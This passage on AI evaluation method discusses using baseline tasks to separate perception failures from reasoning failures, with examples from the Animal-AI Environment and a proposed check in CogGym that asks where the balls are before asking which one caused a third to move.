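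Baseline tasks help with either approach. The children and the agents in the Animal-AI Environment were about equally good at basic navigation, so the agents' failures at detours were probably not caused by poor steering. But the children also had years of experience with solid objects, and baseline tasks cannot control for that difference.

Researchers could add similar checks to CogGym. Before asking a model which of two balls caused a third to move, they could ask where each ball was at the start and end of the video. If the model gets the positions wrong, its answer about causes is little evidence of how it reasons about them. If it gets the positions right and still names the wrong ball, poor vision is a much less likely explanation, and the researchers can start working out which rule would lead to that mistake.
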